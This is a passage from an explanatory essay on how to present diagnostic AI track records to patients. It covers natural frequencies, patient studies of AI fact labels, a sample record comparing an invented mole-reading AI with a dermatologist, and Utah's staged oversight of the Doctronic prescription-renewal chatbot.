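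She should find out whether the melanoma the app missed looked like the mole on her calf. If it did, she shouldn't accept an all-clear from any copy of that version of the app.

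## Presenting a record so that patients can use it

Ruth could judge the app's miss better if she had its full record in a form she could read. The record should give missed cancers and false alarms separately, as counts, next to the same figures for the doctor she would otherwise see. It should also give the number and kind of patients tested, the software version and the date.

### Counts from one group

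Natural frequencies are counts that all come from the same group of people. In percentages, the invented AI's record is that 5% of people have melanoma, and that the AI flags 94% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles. To find the chance that a flagged mole is a melanoma, Ruth would have to work out:

0.05 × 0.94 / (0.05 × 0.94 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.198

In natural frequencies, 50 of 1,000 people have melanoma, and the AI flags 47 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 who don't have it. So 47 of its 237 flags are right, or about one in five.

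Counts "out of 100" can still mislead patients. Someone who reads that the AI flags 94 of 100 melanomas and 20 of 100 harmless moles may conclude that 94 of 114 flags (82%) are right, because the two groups of 100 don't show how rare melanoma is. The group also has to be large enough to give whole numbers. Among 100 people there would be only 5 melanomas, and the AI would miss 0.3 of one.

In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors four diagnostic problems. The doctors solved 10% of them when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as natural frequencies. In *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled 35 articles and found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to about 24%.

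One criticism is that natural frequencies help mainly because part of the arithmetic is already done. That is a good reason to use them for patients. But even with them, about three quarters of people still got the answer wrong, so a record should print the share of flags that are right rather than leave readers to calculate it.

### What patients ask of a label

An AI fact label is a short summary of what a system does and how well, modelled on the labels on food and medicines. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (Yoo, Stroud and colleagues, 2025), 18 US heart patients tried two such labels on screen and talked through their reactions. One was for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat, and the other for a system that predicts low blood pressure during surgery.

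Several patients found the accuracy figures reassuring, and three mentioned the number of people tested (400,000 for the watch). Four wanted to know what the errors would mean for them. One asked what happens to "the other 12 percent" if a system is 88% accurate. Patients also asked how clinicians compare with the AI at detecting symptoms and whether a clinician would check its results. Some asked about insurance.

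Even a careful reader of the watch label would have been left with some of these questions. The label's summary gave an accuracy of 84%, and its accuracy screen explained that predictions were correct 84 times out of 100. That figure was the positive predictive value. Sensitivity, which shows how many irregular heartbeats the watch misses, appeared only if the patient pressed "read more".

One patient said she probably wouldn't trust anything less than 75% accurate. A single threshold like this works badly if the label doesn't specify which measure of accuracy it uses. She would reject both the invented AI (20%) and the invented dermatologist (32%) if the label gave positive predictive value, but she would accept someone who calls every mole harmless (95%) if it gave overall accuracy.

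Performance figures help some patients more than others. In the heart app experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people with high health literacy were 22.0 percentage points more likely to trust an app when its stated performance was high rather than low, compared with only 11.1 points for people with low health literacy. High stated performance also increased willingness to use the app by 19.4 points among people with high numeracy and 9.8 points among those with low numeracy.

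A bad detector would harm people with low literacy just as much, so they probably found the figures harder to use. A regulator's approval didn't make up for this, since it raised willingness to use the app by 19.9 points among people with high literacy but only 5.8 among those with low literacy. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the format of the figures, so it is still unknown whether natural frequencies would close the gap.

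### A sample record

The record below uses the invented results for the AI and Ruth's dermatologist, with further invented details that a patient would need.

| | AI mole reader | Ruth's dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 adults with a mole that worried their family doctor | The same 1,000 |
| Skin colour | 870 light, 100 medium, 30 dark | The same |
| Melanomas missed, of 50 | 3 | 6 |
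| Likely range in the long run, of 50 | 1 to 8 | 3 to 12 |
| False alarms, of 950 harmless moles | 190 | 95 |
| Flags that were melanoma | 47 of 237 (20 in 100) | 44 of 139 (32 in 100) |
| All-clears that were wrong | 4 in 1,000 | 7 in 1,000 |
| Melanomas that both missed | 1 | 1 |
| People who got no answer | 60 more, 4 of them with melanoma | None |
| How the reader saw the mole | Clinic photograph through a dermatoscope | In person, with a dermatoscope |
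| Who settled the diagnosis | Pathologists, who examined every mole without knowing either answer | The same |
| Version | 4.2, the version now in use | Working without AI |
| Date of test | January to June 2026 | The same |
| Who ran the test | A university hospital, without money from the maker | The same |
| Not tested | Phone photographs, people under 18 | People under 18 |

Every mole in the test had already worried a family doctor, so a much smaller share of flags would be correct among people who photograph any mole they like. The test included only 30 people with dark skin, so a patient with dark skin can learn very little from it.

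**Misses and false alarms.** Ruth can choose a reader by weighing these two lines against each other. The ranges overlap, so the difference between 3 and 6 could be due to chance.

Once Ruth has a result, she needs the line of the record for that result, whether it is a flag or an all-clear. The record gives both readers' wrong all-clears out of 1,000 because "1 in 254" and "1 in 144" are harder to compare, and a hurried patient may take the larger number for the larger risk.

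The line **"Melanomas that both missed"** counts the melanomas that would still be missed if patients like Ruth had a biopsy whenever either reader flagged a mole. It is the only line that shows how much a second reading adds.

The AI rejected 60 photographs as unreadable, so those patients got no answer. If they all went on to see a doctor, the rejections did little harm. If they went home, the AI in effect caught 47 of 54 melanomas, or 87%, which is no better than the dermatologist.

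A useful record states how the AI or physician saw the mole and who made the final diagnosis. Here, the AI had a clear photograph from a clinic, while Ruth's picture was taken in a dim bathroom. Pathologists also examined the cleared moles, so the count of misses is complete.

**Version and date.** The counts show how version 4.2 of the AI and the dermatologist working without AI performed in the first half of 2026.

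**Who ran the test and what it left out**

The last line matters most to Ruth today because she learns from it that nobody has tested the AI on photographs like hers.

Few clinics could fill in the right-hand column for an individual dermatologist. They could instead use the average for dermatologists on similar patients, if they label it as an average and give the spread between the best and worst dermatologists.

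### A record that earns autonomy in stages

Regulators can also use a record to decide how much a system may do unsupervised. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. Renewing a prescription isn't diagnosis, but regulators could use the same approach to decide how much diagnostic systems may do unsupervised.

Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start new drugs or change a treatment. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of drugs at 192, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

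The service launched in January 2026. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), in phase one a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and in phase two a physician reviews it soon afterwards. Healthesystems reports that phase one covers the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000. Medical Economics (2026) instead describes 250 reviewed decisions for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a much weaker test than reviewing every case.

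Fierce Healthcare also gives results for the first five months. Per 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6 |
| AI declined to renew (28) | 19 | 9 |

Physicians approved 91% of the recommended renewals on first review. When a second physician reviewed the ones the first had questioned, the share approved by at least one physician rose to 97%. The 97% figure favors the AI, because the second review could only add approvals. But the second physician usually approved the questioned renewals, so some of the disagreement with the AI reflects differences between physicians.

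These figures measure agreement with doctors who work for Doctronic, not whether patients stay well. The Stanford scholar Michelle Mello criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun an independent review. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

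Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found some refusals too cautious. That might be an improvement, but the phase one figures would then describe a system with stricter approval standards than the one patients are using.

Utah set pass marks for another company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall below both marks. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the 250-case test by luck about one time in eight, but would almost never pass the 1,000-case test.

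In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic programme (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The state kept it going and set up a joint working group with the board. In July, doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal, although the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). By October, Utah's experiment also included Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

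Doctronic must give the state its monthly agreement rates, separately for approvals and refusals. It must also tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it uses their data and where to complain. The agreement doesn't list these rates among the required disclosures to patients, so a patient could use the service without ever seeing its record.

An AI that reads moles could go through the same stages, but the pass mark should depend on the number of melanomas tested rather than the number of patients, even if reaching it takes years. Among 250 patients like those in the sample record, only about 12 would have melanoma, and an AI that caught all 12 could still miss more than a fifth of melanomas in the long run.

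### Testing whether a record helps

A label that works ought to lower patients' trust in a poor AI, so a clinic can't tell whether its label works by asking patients whether they trust the AI more after reading it.

People can also report similar levels of trust but rely on forecasts to different degrees. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), 325 people used a computer's probabilities to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. Different groups saw the probabilities in different forms. Average trust ratings were about the same across groups, except for one whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, but some groups' decisions followed the forecasts much more closely than others'.

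People tend to underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones. By one study's formula, 90% feels like about 79%, and 5% like about 11%. When the researchers exaggerated the probabilities in their forecasts to cancel this out, people followed the forecasts most closely, though that doesn't necessarily mean they made better decisions. The figures in a diagnostic track record shouldn't be exaggerated this way, because patients and doctors need the true ones to compare sources.

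A better test would have people choose between an AI and a dermatologist many times, with the AI's record better in half of the choices and the dermatologist's better in the other half. Suppose people who see no record choose the AI half the time, whether its record is better or worse. With a regulator's logo on the label, they choose it 70% of the time in both cases. With the sample record, they choose it 80% of the time when its record is better and 25% when it is worse. The logo increases overall reliance on the AI more, but only the sample record helps people choose the option with the better record.

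Patients also have to decide when to follow a source. The framework by Guo and colleagues distinguishes the harm of relying on an AI too much or too little from the harm of following it in the wrong cases.

Take 100 moles on which an AI and a dermatologist disagree, so that exactly one of them is right each time. On the 70 sharp photographs, the AI is right 56 times. On the 30 blurred ones, it is right only 4 times, while the dermatologist, who sees the mole itself, is right 26 times. For simplicity, every correct answer counts the same:

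| | Follows the AI on sharp photographs (of 70) | Follows the AI on blurred photographs (of 30) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 70 | 0 | 82 |
| People who see no record | 44 | 6 | 62 |
| People who see one overall accuracy figure | 56 | 14 | 63 |

People who see no record follow the AI in 50 cases, when the ideal is 70, and get 62 answers right. If they had followed it in the best 50 cases, all of them sharp photographs, they would have got 70 right. The ideal decision-maker gets 82 right. So they lose 12 correct answers (82 − 70) by relying on the AI too little, and 8 more (70 − 62) by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by 22, the ideal decision-maker's lead in correct answers over the better single source, which gives 55% and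 36%.

People who see the overall figure follow the AI 70 times, which is the right number, but they get only one more answer right. The 19 answers they lose all come from following the AI in the wrong cases. Separate counts for sharp and blurred photographs might fix that, but a higher accuracy figure or a more persuasive label can't.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

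In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heat map of the words behind its answer. Reliance loss was about the same in both groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy figure. The reason isn't clear, since one overall figure doesn't show which reviews the AI gets wrong. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it was nearly the best strategy, so this experiment is a poor guide to choosing between two good sources.

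### Overload, avoidance and selective disclosure

The sample record has 15 lines, which is a lot for a worried patient. One of Yoo and colleagues' interviewees called their label "too much reading for a patient" and wanted a short paragraph or an explanation from the doctor. In Zhu's experiment, participants found a label too mentally demanding in 27% of ratings, even though 78% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Patients in general would probably find it too demanding more often.

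A clinic could give the full record to patients who want it and have the doctor start with a short summary, such as: "Of 50 people with melanoma, the AI missed 3 and I missed 6. Of 950 people without it, the AI would have sent 190 for a biopsy and I would have sent 95. Nobody has tested the AI on phone photographs." This takes less than half a minute to say and includes the figures Ruth most needs.

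A more serious objection is that doctors may avoid difficult patients when their results are published. After Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgeons' death rates, Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart specialists there. Of the surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states and concluded that publishing death rates had led to worse results for sicker patients. Other research found no sign that older New Yorkers had lost access to surgery, so the size of the problem is disputed.

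A dermatologist could protect a record by sending patients with doubtful moles to a colleague, or by removing nearly every mole. The count of false alarms would reveal the unnecessary removals. To discourage referrals made to protect the record, it could include every patient who came to the dermatologist and list those sent elsewhere on a separate line. An AI's developer can also avoid hard cases by having the software reject difficult photographs, so the sample record counts the people who got no answer.

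Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose an AI catches 88% of melanomas in the long run, and its developer tests it on five separate sets of 50 melanomas. The best of the five results will typically be about 93%. If the developer publishes only that result, the record will be misleading even though its numbers are true. Registering each test publicly before it starts would make the other four results harder to hide.

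Doctronic's proposal to Utah shows how an incomplete figure can leave readers unable to tell whether the AI or the clinician did better more often. It cites a study of 500 urgent care visits in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. When the two differed, experts judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of cases. The proposal's summary doesn't give the share in which the clinician did better, which could be from zero to 63.9%. Two of the study's authors are Doctronic's founders.

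A standard form with fixed lines would make such gaps visible, because a developer would have to write "not tested" where it had no result. Some patients in Yoo's study liked a label more when it listed what nobody had checked, but another lost confidence after reading that a device had no FDA clearance. Developers therefore have a reason to leave out unflattering lines, and a voluntary form would probably be least complete for the systems patients most need to be warned about.
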